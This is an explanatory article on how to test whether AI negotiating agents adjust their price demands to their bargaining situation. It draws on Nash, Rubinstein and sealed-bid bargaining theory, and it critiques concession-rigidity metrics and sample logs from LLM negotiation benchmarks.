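# How to Tell Whether a Negotiating Agent's Demands Ignore Its Bargaining Situation

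## What a demand should respond to, and by how much

In bargaining, two or more parties who could all gain from a deal try to agree on its terms. They share an interest in reaching some agreement, but their interests conflict over which one. Examples include house sales, wage rounds, trade treaties and quarrels over housework. Much of the modern mathematical theory goes back to a paper John Nash published in 1950, and a good part of the later work concerns where the deal should fall, given what each side stands to gain and lose.

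Companies and research groups build agents, most of them on top of large language models, that bargain for a person or a firm. The agent names a price, reads the reply, and decides whether to accept, counter or leave. It can go wrong by asking for too much or too little. It can also ask for the same thing whatever its situation, because training has left it with a habit of asking for, say, $95,000. Recognising that second fault requires knowing both the price and how far it should have moved when the situation changed. Bargaining theory gives figures for that movement, but they differ depending on the assumptions.

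### A machine, a seller and a buyer

Suppose a seller agent holds a machine that is worth $60,000 to it if talks fail, and the only interested buyer will pay at most $100,000. These figures are the parties' reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. The prices between them make up the bargaining range, and the width of that range, $40,000, is the surplus, or the total gain from a sale. The sale price determines only how the parties divide the surplus. At $70,000, the seller gains $10,000 and the buyer gains $30,000, and a price of $90,000 reverses these gains. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives a similar example of a house sale, with reservation prices of £50,000 for the seller and £70,000 for the buyer and a likely sale price of £60,000.

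People often confuse a party's disagreement payoff with its outside option. The disagreement payoff is what the party gets while talks continue without agreement, or if they collapse. For the seller, this is the machine itself, worth $60,000. An outside option is an alternative the party can take by leaving the talks, such as another dealer's standing offer. Negotiation courses use the term BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) for both. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests language models on business-school negotiation exercises, defines it as the payoff a party can secure if negotiations fail. That definition is good enough for scoring a finished deal but not for predicting how a demand should move, since a disagreement payoff of $70,000 and a rival offer of $70,000 can call for different prices.

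An agent's demand is the price it asks for at a given moment, including the least it will accept. To measure how the demand answers to circumstances, change one fact and compare:

response slope = change in the demand ÷ change in the fact

If the machine's value to the seller rises from $60,000 to $70,000 and the seller's demand rises from $80,000 to $85,000, the response slope is 5,000/10,000, or one half. The predicted slope is the slope that a stated bargaining model implies for the same change. Rigidity is a response slope near zero when the predicted slope is clearly not zero.

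A seller that opens at $98,000 and barely lowers its price may be greedy or well informed, but it is not rigid by that definition if it would have opened at a different price had its own position been different. A seller also makes no mistake by keeping its price the same after a change that should not affect it.

In the simplest models, agents demand the agreed price immediately, while real agents open high and come down. A constant markup doesn't affect the comparison between two demands, because it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But an agent might open at $110,000 in every case and still raise the lowest price it accepts from $80,000 to $85,000 when its fallback improves. The lowest price it accepts is the part of its demand that decides the deal, so comparing only opening prices would wrongly suggest that the agent hadn't responded.

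### Half of every dollar

Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable settlement between two rational, equally skilled bargainers should meet, rather than modelling their offers and counter-offers. The settlement should leave no gain unclaimed and treat identically placed parties alike. It should not depend on the units used to measure either party's satisfaction, or change when deals that nobody would have picked are ruled out. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over disagreement. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, write this product as (u1 − q1)(u2 − q2), where each u is a party's payoff from the deal and each q is its payoff without one.

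In the machine sale, with the price p in thousands of dollars, the product is

(p − 60) × (100 − p)

The product is 300 at a price of 70 (10 × 30) or 90 (30 × 10), and it peaks at 400 at a price of 80 (20 × 20). As long as both sides value each extra dollar equally, the product is largest at the midpoint between the seller's disagreement payoff and the buyer's limit. If the machine is instead worth 70 to the seller, the product becomes (p − 70) × (100 − p), which peaks at 85. Raising the disagreement payoff by $10,000 therefore raises the price by $5,000, a predicted slope of one half.

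The midpoint rises by only half of any improvement in the seller's fallback because the improvement also shrinks the surplus. If the fallback improves by $10,000, the lowest price the seller would accept rises by the full $10,000. But the surplus falls from $40,000 to $30,000, and the seller bears half of that loss, so the midpoint rises by $5,000, to $85,000. With the original fallback, the midpoint also rises to $85,000 if the seller learns that the buyer can pay $110,000 instead of $100,000.

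*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests language models on economic games played in ordinary language, also treats the midpoint as the fairest price in its buyer-and-seller game and scores each sale by its distance from that price. Such a score cannot detect rigidity in a single setting, because an agent that asked for $80,000 in every negotiation would get a perfect fairness score on the original machine sale, where $80,000 is the midpoint.

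Equal division is an assumption, and it can fail. Muthoo gives the main reasons: the party more eager to finish, or more afraid of the talks breaking down, gets the smaller share. Suppose the seller can expect a fraction s of the surplus instead of half. The price is then

p = seller's disagreement payoff + s × (buyer's limit − seller's disagreement payoff)

and the predicted slopes change with it. The price should move by 1 − s for each dollar added to the seller's disagreement payoff and by s for each dollar added to the buyer's known limit. A strong seller that takes three quarters of the surplus sells at $90,000. Raise its disagreement payoff to $70,000 and the price goes to $92,500, a slope of only one quarter.

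So a weak response to its own fallback may mean that an agent is strong rather than rigid. Its response to the buyer's end of the bargaining range helps distinguish the two. The slopes on the two ends must add up to one, because raising both ends by $10,000 has to raise the price by $10,000. A seller that hardly moves with its own fallback should therefore move almost dollar for dollar with what it knows about the buyer's end. If it moves with neither, no value of s can explain its demands.

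People do not reach the predicted slope either. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had subjects bargain against changing opponents over a sum of known size, with unequal, randomly drawn disagreement payoffs that both sides could see. The subjects responded only about half as much as theory predicts, both to their own disagreement payoff and to the opponent's. The shortfall appeared in early and late rounds, and moderate changes in the stakes did not remove it. Risk aversion could not explain it, but a simple model in which people care about the other side's payoff could. In the machine example, a human seller might add about $2,500 where Nash's solution adds $5,000. That slope of one quarter is a muted response, but only a slope near zero should be called rigid. A language model that learned from human bargaining might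 well show the same muted response.

### When a rival offer should change nothing

Suppose instead that the machine is still worth $60,000 to the seller, but another dealer has made a firm offer of $70,000 for it. Economists long treated an offer like this as the seller's fallback, which here would raise the price to $85,000. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) called this practice naive and compared its prediction with a different one.

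They reason that the seller can collect the dealer's $70,000 only by leaving the buyer. Without a rival, an equally patient seller and buyer would settle at $80,000, so the seller will not leave for $70,000. The buyer knows this and can ignore the threat. Muthoo similarly notes that even a rival offer of £59,000 is useless to a seller who can expect £60,000. The threat becomes credible once the dealer offers more than $80,000. If the dealer offers $85,000, the buyer must match it but need add no more than a token amount, so the price becomes $85,000.

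This is the outside option principle. An outside option affects the deal only if it is better than what its holder would have got without it, and then the deal rises to equal the option and goes no higher. The gap between this rule and the older habit is wide:

| Rival's standing offer | Price under the outside option principle | Price if the offer counted as a disagreement payoff |
|---|---|---|
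| $70,000 | $80,000 | $85,000 |
| $79,000 | $80,000 | $89,500 |
| $85,000 | $85,000 | $92,500 |
| $95,000 | $95,000 | $97,500 |

In the laboratory, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton found that the strategic prediction did well against the conventional one.

Sometimes the correct response to a better rival offer is to leave the demand unchanged, so an unchanged demand does not by itself show rigidity. The principle requires an agent to hold at $80,000 while the rival's offer climbs from $60,000 to $79,000. If the agent still holds at $80,000 while the offer climbs from $85,000 to $95,000, it is demanding less than the rival is offering. The predicted price has a slope of zero when the rival's offer is below $80,000 and a slope of one when it is above, and a comparison that spans $80,000 can mix the two. Between rival offers of $70,000 and $85,000, for example, the predicted price rises by $5,000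 for a change of $15,000, which gives a slope of one third even though the curve has that slope nowhere.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish three ways in which parties can fail to agree, and use the distinction to decide whether a payoff belongs in Nash's product or under the outside option principle. One party may walk out and take the best alternative elsewhere. An event outside their control may end the talks, such as a new technology that makes the machine worthless or a spending freeze at the buyer's firm. Or the talks may drag on indefinitely. The payoff from walking out follows the outside option principle. The payoffs from an outside interruption and from endless delay enter the disagreement point, in proportions that depend on which of the two the parties have more reason to fear.

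*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) presents one model in which bargainers dislike waiting and another in which they fear a breakdown. Both lead to Nash's solution as the pressure becomes very small, provided the disagreement point is chosen to suit the pressure. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein cover the case where both pressures are present. If outside events break off talks at rate λ and a party discounts the future at rate ρ, the disagreement payoff is the breakdown payoff multiplied by λ/(λ + ρ), counting endless delay as zero.

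Suppose a breakdown in talks over the machine would leave the seller with $70,000, perhaps because an insurer or a partner would then step in, while delay still leaves the seller with the usual $60,000. If the fear of breakdown dominates, the full extra $10,000 counts and the price is $85,000. If impatience dominates, almost none of it counts and the price stays near $80,000. If the rates of breakdown and impatience are equal, and both parties are equally impatient, half of it counts and the price is $82,500. The predicted slope, meaning the rise in price for each extra dollar the seller would get in a breakdown, can therefore be anywhere between zero and one half.

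Muthoo also distinguishes a party's inside option, which is the benefit it gets while bargaining continues. A homeowner who enjoys living in the house is in less of a hurry to sell it. In the machine sale, the inside option is whatever the machine earns in the seller's workshop during the negotiation. It strengthens the seller's position as long as neither side has an outside option good enough to determine the price instead.

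How much a demand should change with the BATNA therefore depends on the rules of the negotiation, which an instruction such as "your BATNA is $70,000" does not specify. In *PieArena*, two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds and receive their BATNAs automatically if they fail to agree, so the figure seems closer to a disagreement payoff than to an offer that a side must leave the negotiation to take. A tester who wants the outside option principle to apply has to write the scenario so that the seller can leave early and take the other offer.

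The principle also holds under narrower conditions than its logic suggests. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that it depends on a bargainer hearing the other side's offer before leaving. If a seller can make an offer and hang up as soon as the buyer refuses, as in a deal over the telephone, the threat to leave may or may not be credible, and several outcomes become possible. A later paper, *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, replaces the fixed rival offer with a second buyer who values the good less. The principle still holds if players ignore the history of the talks. If they may react to it, the seller can end up with anything from half of the high-value buyer's surplus to all of it. For the machine, that means any price from $80,000 to $100,000, which is too wide a range to judge a demand against. The prediction stays precise when the rival offer is firm and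 non-negotiable, as Muthoo's worked example assumes.

### Patience

If waiting did not make a deal worth less, the seller could repeat $99,000 every morning and the buyer $61,000, and neither would have a reason to concede. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, bargaining power comes entirely from how much each party loses by waiting. One party proposes a division of the surplus, and the other either accepts or makes a counterproposal one round later. They continue to alternate, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each party has a discount factor, written d1 for the party who proposes first and d2 for the other. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a gain received one round later is worth 90 percent of the same gain now.

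To find the solution, let x be the share the first party keeps when it proposes, and y the share the second party keeps when it proposes. A proposer has no reason to leave the other side more than that side could get by refusing and waiting one round. The second party, by refusing, would get y one round later, worth d2 × y today. So

x = 1 − d2 × y, and by the same argument y = 1 − d1 × x

Substituting one equation into the other gives the first proposer's share:

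x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

In equilibrium the parties agree at once. The rounds of haggling never happen; the prospect of them sets the terms.

With both discount factors at 0.9, the opener's share is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. The extra three points above one half come from making the first offer. If the seller opens, the machine sells for about $81,050. If the buyer is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, the seller's share rises to 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, and the price to about $88,570. The seller should therefore ask for about $7,500 more when the buyer is less patient, even if the machine, its value to the seller and the buyer's limit stay the same.

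The least the seller will accept should also be higher when the buyer is impatient. When the buyer proposes, the seller should accept any share worth at least d1 × x, which is what it would get by refusing. That is about $78,950 against the patient buyer and about $85,710 against the impatient one. If an agent raises its asking price for an impatient buyer but still accepts $79,000, the higher price doesn't reflect a change in what it will settle for.

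The effect of a change in patience on the price depends on the starting level. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 adds $7,500 to the price, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 adds less than $4,000. A prediction therefore has to specify both the starting and ending discount factors. The advantage of going first fades as the rounds get shorter. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that, as their length approaches zero, the first party's share approaches ρ2/(ρ1 + ρ2), where each ρ is a party's discount rate. If the rates are equal, the parties split the surplus evenly and the price is again $80,000.

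Patience also slightly changes the figures given by the outside option principle. With both discount factors at 0.9, the result in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* implies that a rival offer starts to matter at about $78,950 rather than $80,000. If the seller proposes first, a rival offer of $85,000 leads to a price of $86,500, because the buyer would have to wait a round after refusing. The round numbers in the table above assume that the delay between offers is negligible.

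The predicted price also depends heavily on the form the cost of waiting takes. Suppose each round costs each party a fixed sum, perhaps in lawyers' fees, instead of shrinking the gains in proportion. Rubinstein showed that whoever has the lower cost then takes nearly everything. Suppose the buyer loses $1,000 a round and the seller opens. The seller sells at $100,000 whether it loses $900 or $800 a round, so the predicted slope between those costs is zero. If its cost rises to $1,100, the price falls to $61,000. Few people would bargain like this, and probably few would want an agent that did. But the case shows that "time pressure" in a scenario leaves the predicted price largely open until someone states what a round of delay costs. A known last round changes the prediction again, because the parties can reason backwards from it.

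At the other extreme, when delay does not reduce the value of a deal, Rubinstein's formula gives no prediction, because both discount factors are 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Shapira and colleagues vary the discount factors between 0.8 and 1 in the game where two players divide a sum of money, but their buyer-and-seller game has no discounting, so impatience cannot explain any price an agent quotes in it.

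Experiments with people support this theory only in part. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* used unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all shaped the outcome, with a bias towards refusing lopsided offers. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied discount factors, outside options, the chance that talks would end and the order of moves. The data largely refuted the theory's exact predictions. For example, players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted. But where the theory predicted a larger difference between two conditions, behaviour also differed more. The theory thus predicted the direction in which demands move better than their level, which is encouraging for anyone measuring slopes, since a slope is a difference between conditions.

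### When neither side knows the other's limit

Everything so far assumes that both parties know the whole bargaining range, but a real seller usually knows its own value and has to guess the buyer's. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed the simplest case. The seller writes down an asking price and the buyer writes down a bid, each without seeing the other's. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade, and in the most studied version the price is halfway between the two. Each party's best offer rises with its own reservation price and depends on its beliefs about the other's.

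To put the machine into this setting, suppose each party's value could be anything from $40,000 to $120,000, with every figure equally likely, and that both know this. There is an equilibrium in which both offers are straight-line functions of private value. In thousands of dollars:

seller's ask = 2/3 × own value + 33.3

buyer's bid = 2/3 × own value + 20

The seller's rule balances a higher price against lost sales. Under the buyer's rule, bids spread evenly up to a maximum of 100. If the seller raises its ask a by one dollar, it gains fifty cents on every sale it still makes, because the price is halfway between ask and bid. It also loses the sales in which the bid was only just high enough, each of which would have earned it a − v, where v is the seller's own value. The two effects balance when (100 − a)/2 = a − v, which gives the rule above, a = (100 + 2v)/3. *Computing Best-Response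 Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) restates this equilibrium on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports that a program that repeatedly computes best replies reaches it when started from truthful bidding.

A seller with a value of $60,000 therefore asks for about $73,300, and a buyer with a limit of $100,000 bids about $86,700. They trade at $80,000, as before. If the seller's value rises to $70,000, its predicted ask rises to $80,000. The ask rises by two thirds of the increase in value, but the price rises by only one third, because it is the average of the two offers and the buyer's hasn't changed. With complete information, both rose by one half. A tester who used one half as the standard would therefore wrongly conclude that a sensible seller was overreacting if they measured its asks, or underreacting if they measured prices.

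When the buyer's limit is private, the seller's ask should also respond only to evidence about the limit, not to the limit itself. If the buyer's actual limit rises to $110,000 and the seller cannot find out, the ask should not change. By the balance condition above, a seller who learns that bids can run as high as $110,000 instead of $100,000 should raise its ask by a third of the difference, about $3,300. In a negotiation of several rounds, such evidence comes mainly from the buyer's offers, so an unchanged demand is suspect only after the agent has seen evidence that should have changed it. Shapira and colleagues recall a related classical result that a seller unsure of the buyer's value can do best by keeping to one fixed price.

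When both sides keep their values private, they miss some worthwhile trades. In the straight-line equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer values the machine at least $20,000 more than the seller does. A seller that values it at $85,000 asks for $90,000, and a buyer that values it at $100,000 bids $86,700, so they don't trade even though both could have gained. A failed deal therefore doesn't prove that the demand was bad. The highest bid any buyer makes is $100,000, so a seller that values the machine above that never sells, and its ask has no predicted slope worth testing.

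The two-thirds figure is a prediction about bargainers who have settled on one particular equilibrium, in which offers follow straight lines. Leininger, Linhart and Radner (1989), in *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information*, found that the same game has infinitely many other equilibria, ranging from nearly efficient to ones with no gains at all. In one family of them, offers rise in steps. On the flat part of a step, the seller asks the same price even when its own value changes, and it is right to do so if the buyer's bids also come in steps. This is a serious problem for any test that changes a value by a small amount and expects the demand to move. A larger change reduces the problem because it is likely to cross a step. Human behaviour also gives some reason to prefer the straight-line equilibrium, since subjects in the eight experiments of *The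 Sealed Bid Mechanism* behaved in a way broadly consistent with it. Still, two thirds is a looser prediction than the midpoint is for two equally placed parties with full information.

### Predicted slopes for the machine sale

Prices below are in thousands of dollars. The seller's value is 60 and the buyer's limit is 100, unless a row changes either number or its model replaces it. The slopes describe the agreed price unless the row mentions the ask.

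| Fact that changes | Predicted result | Predicted slope | Model assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's disagreement payoff, 60 to 70 | Price from 80 to 85 | 1/2 | Nash's solution, equal division |
| Buyer's limit, known to the seller, 100 to 110 | Price from 80 to 85 | 1/2 | Nash's solution, equal division |
| Seller's disagreement payoff, 60 to 70, strong seller | Price from 90 to 92.5 | 1/4 | Nash's solution, seller takes 3/4 of the surplus |
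| Seller's payoff after an outside breakdown, 60 to 70 | Price from 80 to 82.5 | 1/4 (from 0 to 1/2 as the fear of breakdown grows) | Nash's solution, breakdown and impatience equally strong |
| Rival's firm offer, 60 to 70 | Price stays at 80 | 0 | Outside option principle, equal patience, negligible delay |
| Rival's firm offer, 85 to 95 | Price from 85 to 95 | 1 | Outside option principle, equal patience, negligible delay |
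| Buyer's discount factor, 0.9 to 0.8 | Price from 81.05 to 88.57 | About 7.5 for this drop of 0.1; not constant | Rubinstein's alternating offers, seller opens, seller's factor 0.9 |
| Seller's own value, 60 to 70, limits private | Ask from 73.3 to 80 | 2/3 for the ask, 1/3 for the price | Chatterjee and Samuelson's straight-line equilibrium, values from 40 to 120 |
| Highest bid the seller thinks possible, 100 to 110 | Ask from 73.3 to 76.7 | 1/3 for the ask | Seller's best reply to evenly spread sealed bids |
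| Buyer's actual limit, 100 to 110, seller cannot observe it | Ask stays at 73.3 | 0 for the ask | Chatterjee and Samuelson's straight-line equilibrium, values from 40 to 120 |

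## What the record of offers shows and what it hides

To check whether a seller's demands move as they should, a tester will usually start with the logs, which already contain the offers. One party's offers, plotted against rounds or time, form its concession curve. This curve can give the wrong impression of a seller that opens at $100,000, making it look stubborn if it has reached only $97,000 when the talks end, or accommodating if it has reached $70,000. The easiest way to see why is to draw curves from known rules and check how much of each rule a reader could recover from the offers.

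### Early, steady and late conceders

In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) built offers from simple rules called tactics. Each tactic depends on one factor, such as the time left, the resources left or the other side's behaviour. A strategy mixes the tactics and can change their weights during the talks, for instance by shifting weight from tactics that copy the other side to tactics that depend on the time left.

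The time-based tactic is still in use. A simplified version appears in work on software for freight brokers, who raise their offers to trucking firms round by round: Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*. For a seller that comes down from $100,000 to the machine's value of $60,000, the same formula becomes, in thousands of dollars,

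price = 100 − 40 × t^(1/β)

Here t runs from 0 at the opening offer to 1 at the last round, and β determines how the seller spreads its concessions over that time. When β is below 1, the seller concedes late, a style known as Boulware after a General Electric executive who made one offer in wage talks and stood by it. When β equals 1, it concedes in equal steps, and when β is above 1, it concedes early.

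In round 4 of 10, for example, t is 3/9, or one third. A late conceder with β = 0.5 squares t, so it has given up one ninth of the $40,000 and asks for $95,600. An early conceder with β = 2 takes the square root of t, about 0.58, and asks for $76,900.

| Round | Late (β = 0.5) | Steady (β = 1) | Early (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 99.5 | 95.6 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 98.0 | 91.1 | 81.1 |
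| 4 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 76.9 |
| 5 | 92.1 | 82.2 | 73.3 |
| 6 | 87.7 | 77.8 | 70.2 |
| 7 | 82.2 | 73.3 | 67.3 |
| 8 | 75.8 | 68.9 | 64.7 |
| 9 | 68.4 | 64.4 | 62.3 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

All three sellers are willing to give up the same $40,000, but a log shows this only if the talks run to the end. If the buyer walks away after round 4, the late conceder has come down by $4,400 and the early one by $23,100. A more extreme late conceder, with β = 0.2, would still be asking for about $97,900 in round 6. Its offers would have barely changed by then, even though it would be willing to sell at its own value four rounds later.

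The formula also gives a response slope. When the machine's value to the seller rises, the demand at time t rises by t^(1/β) times the increase. If the value rises from $60,000 to $70,000, the curve ends at $70,000 instead of $60,000. None of the sellers asks for more in round 1. In round 5, the late conceder asks for about $2,000 more, the steady one $4,400 and the early one $6,700. By round 10, all three ask for the full $10,000 more.

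A seller whose programmer typed in 60 as the end point, and never connected it to the machine's value, would have a slope of zero in every round. Its offers on the original sale would still match the table to the dollar.

### A curve that holds, drops and holds again

The time-based curves can speed up or slow down but cannot do one and then the other. A real bargainer may hold for a few rounds, give way quickly and then hold again. To describe that pattern, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, fitted a different curve to the offers of people and language models haggling over a house:

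y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

The offer is y and the round is x. The function tanh climbs from −1 to 1, steeply in the middle and almost flat at either end. The four parameters do the following:

- d is the midpoint of the movement.
- b is half the total movement, so offers range between d − b and d + b.
- a is the pace. A larger a, ignoring its sign, squeezes the movement into fewer rounds. With b positive, a negative a means falling offers.
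- c sets the timing. The steepest point comes at round c/a.

For a seller moving between $100,000 and $60,000, d is 80 and b is 20, in thousands of dollars. If the steepest point falls halfway between rounds 5 and 6 and the pace is 1, the seller asks for $98,100 in round 4, $89,200 in round 5, $70,800 in round 6 and $61,900 in round 7. The price hardly moves before or after that drop. At a pace of 0.2, the seller comes down from $94,300 to $65,700 over the ten rounds, in steps of roughly $2,000 to $4,000.

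The curve is a flexible and easily interpreted description of a long record, but some of its labels need care. Shah and colleagues call d the anchor and, when reporting results, define it as the opening offer relative to the middle of the bargaining range. But two sellers with the same d can make different opening offers. The seller above, with d at 80, opens near $100,000, while a seller that asks for $80,000 throughout also has d at 80. Shah and colleagues also swap the names for early and late conceders when they reproduce the older time-based formula.

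A bigger difficulty is that a good fit is only weak evidence that the agent followed the fitted curve. The house negotiations lasted about five turns on average, and a curve with four adjustable numbers can pass close to most sets of four or five offers.

### The Concession-Rigidity Index

From the fitted curve Shah and colleagues compute a score that they call the Concession-Rigidity Index:

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

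T is the number of rounds, and 1.32/|a| is meant to be the length of the burst in which the agent makes most of its concessions. With T = 10, the seller with a pace of 1 has a burst of 1.32 rounds and scores 1 − 0.132, or about 0.87. With a pace of 0.2, the burst lasts 6.6 rounds and the score is 0.34.

A high score therefore means the movement is bunched together. The seller that scores 0.87 gives away the whole bargaining range. It would score the same if it gave away $40 in total, because b does not appear in the formula. The score also doesn't depend on whether the seller would have asked for a different price in a different situation.

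The index cannot measure the rigidity of an agent that never changes its offer, which is the agent one would most like to catch. If a seller asks for $95,000 ten times, b is zero, the term containing a vanishes, and every value of a fits equally well. Fitting software may still return a value for a, but it depends on where the search began. The index is almost as unreliable when the curve is nearly flat. In the main experiment, the buyer that Shah and colleagues describe as having the flattest curve received the lowest rigidity score, 0.008, which they took as a sign of over-compliance. But its typical deal was at the lowest price the seller could accept, so it may have moved little because it was getting what it asked for.

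Very gradual movement causes a different problem. Shah and colleagues state that the index lies between 0 and 1, but it is negative whenever |a| × T is below 1.32. With a pace of 0.1 over ten rounds, the seller comes down from $88,400 to $71,600 in nearly a straight line and scores −0.32. With a pace of 0.05 and b raised to about 38, every offer is within $200 of the one in the same round before, but the score is −1.64. No realistic set of offers could show which pair of values is right.

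The results section describes the index differently, as the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats an offer. That share is a sensible quantity, but the formula does not compute it. If offers are rounded to the nearest thousand, the seller with a pace of 1 repeats its previous offer in 4 of the 9 rounds after its opening. That is a share of 0.44, while its index is 0.87.

The constant 1.32 in the formula is also in doubt. Shah and colleagues set the limits of the burst where sech²(ax − c) = 1/2. Since sech² is the slope of tanh and has a maximum of 1, the burst covers the rounds in which offers move at half their top speed or faster, a stretch of 1.76/|a| rounds. The figure 1.32 comes from the points where the curve bends most sharply, at which offers move at two thirds of top speed. Using 1.76 in the formula lowers the two scores from 0.87 and 0.34 to 0.82 and 0.12.

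An appendix offers a revised index that cannot go negative. It equals one minus the share of the talks in which offers move faster than some fraction of their top speed, such as a tenth. The index does not take account of b, although Shah and colleagues say it does, on the grounds that an agent with more to give up moves faster. The calculation divides the speed by its maximum, and b cancels because it is a factor of both. With the cut-off at a tenth, the seller with a pace of 1 scores 0.64 whether it gives up $40,000 or $40. For a flat curve, the index is undefined because the calculation divides zero by zero.

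### Three simpler measures

Simple measures computed directly from the offers avoid most of this trouble. Total movement is the first offer minus the last, divided by the width of the bargaining range. The share of repeated offers is the fraction of rounds after the opening in which the agent asks for the same price again. The round of first concession is the first in which the price drops by more than some minimum, such as $1,000. None requires fitting a curve, and all have a value for a seller that never moves.

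| Seller, ten rounds | CRI | Total movement | Repeated offers | First concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace 1, from 100 to 60 | 0.87 | 100% | 4 of 9 | Round 4 |
| Pace 0.2, from 94.3 to 65.7 | 0.34 | 72% | 0 of 9 | Round 2 |
| Pace 0.1, from 88.4 to 71.6 | −0.32 | 42% | 0 of 9 | Round 2 |
| Asks for 95 throughout | Undefined | 0% | 9 of 9 | Never |

The table counts an offer as repeated if it is the same to the nearest thousand. Some rounding is necessary because an agent can lower its price by a few dollars each time and never repeat an offer exactly. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which language models bargain with a simulated opponent. One prompt in the paper, written by an automatic optimiser, tells a model to make similarly small concessions late in the negotiation, of 0.5 to 2 percent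 of the price range, "to signal firmness".

Total movement also depends on the other side. If the buyer accepts the second offer, the record doesn't show how much further the seller would have moved. Low total movement can come from a stubborn seller or from one whose opening offer was close to what the buyer would pay. Any report of total movement should always include the length of the talks and how they ended.

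### An anchor that holds and a seller that drifts

The sample negotiations from TERMS-Bench show that the shape of an offer curve can mislead. Prices run from 0 to 100. In one negotiation, Claude Opus 4.6 sells an item worth 49.6 to it to a buyer who can pay up to 82.6. It opens at 88, asks for 83 in the second round and 79 in the fourth, and the buyer accepts. Zhang and colleagues call this style "anchor-and-hold". The seller lowered its price by 27 percent of the bargaining range and took 89 percent of the surplus.

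GPT-5.4 looks much softer. It is selling an item it values at 17.8 to a buyer whose limit is about 29.7. It opens at 55, comes down to 34.9 over several friendly rounds, then accepts the buyer's offer of 29.72. Zhang and colleagues class it as an "accepter" that drifts towards the other side's number, and put its share of the surplus at about zero. By their own formula the share is about 100 percent, because 29.72 was the most the buyer could pay.

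The seller's own offers fell by 20.1, or 169 percent of the bargaining range, but never reached a price the buyer could afford. The seller therefore gave up no money it could have had, even though the record shows its concession as the larger one. Across all its deals, GPT-5.4 did take a smaller share than Claude Opus 4.6, 54 percent against 70, so the label may suit the model even though it doesn't suit this negotiation.

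GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, opens as the seller at 90 when the buyer can pay at most 51.6, then rejects the buyer's first counter-offer. Zhang and colleagues call it a "refuser". Its record holds a single offer, so there is no curve. It clearly failed, since a deal was available and it didn't take it. But the log doesn't show whether it would have opened differently if the item's value had been different.

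The same uncertainty applies to the better sellers. Zhang and colleagues sorted 13 models into five such styles and found that none changed style across six kinds of simulated opponent. Fixed scripts would produce that result, but so would good judgement if the opponents called for broadly similar offers, since the models could not see which kind they faced. The styles are also coarse, so a seller could raise every offer by $5,000 when its fallback improved and still be classed as an anchor-and-hold seller.

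### What the log leaves out

Sometimes an agent repeats an offer for a reason that appears nowhere in the exchange. In Nguyen and colleagues' work, freight brokers negotiate towards a target price that a separate pricing system can change during the talks. Suppose a broker has offered a trucking firm $2,000 and the target then drops to $1,900. The offer is now above the target, but withdrawing it would look like bad faith, so the broker repeats $2,000. The trucking firm can't see that the target changed, so the broker appears to be refusing to compromise.

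The rules of the exchange also shape the record. TERMS-Bench doesn't let sellers raise their offers. If a seller asking for $80,000 learns of a firm rival offer of $85,000, it should ask for more under the outside option principle, but the benchmark's rules only let it hold its price or leave. A seller whose offers stay flat may therefore be one that would have raised its price if the rules had allowed it.

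A smooth series of concessions deserves the same suspicion. If the rules forbid retracting a concession, any agent that changes its offer will appear to concede steadily. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) published logs from a tournament of negotiating programs in a simulated freight market. One small language model, acting for a trucking firm, lowered its price from $2,734 to $2,605 over five turns, which looks like patient bargaining. But the rules prohibited raising the price, and the log omits the other side's offers, so nobody can tell what, if anything, the model was responding to.

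Repeated numbers in the same logs don't always mean that a buyer refused to move. On one day, the figure 3022.19 appears three times in a row beside a buyer's name because the model was trying to accept a deal and filled in the price each time, although the format required it to leave the price blank. After the third error, it forfeited the negotiation. Another model made no offers on some days because it was slow and nearly always ran into a 90-second time limit, so its missing offers shouldn't be counted as refusals.

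Offers also show little about the lowest price an agent would accept. A rule-based program in the tournament of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues follows a schedule to make offers but uses a separate threshold to accept them. On its last turn it accepts anything above its floor, whatever it has been asking for. A log can at best put bounds on the lowest acceptable price. If a seller refuses $75,000 in round 4 and accepts $79,000 in round 5, that price was above $75,000 in round 4 and no higher than $79,000 in round 5, and it may have changed in between.

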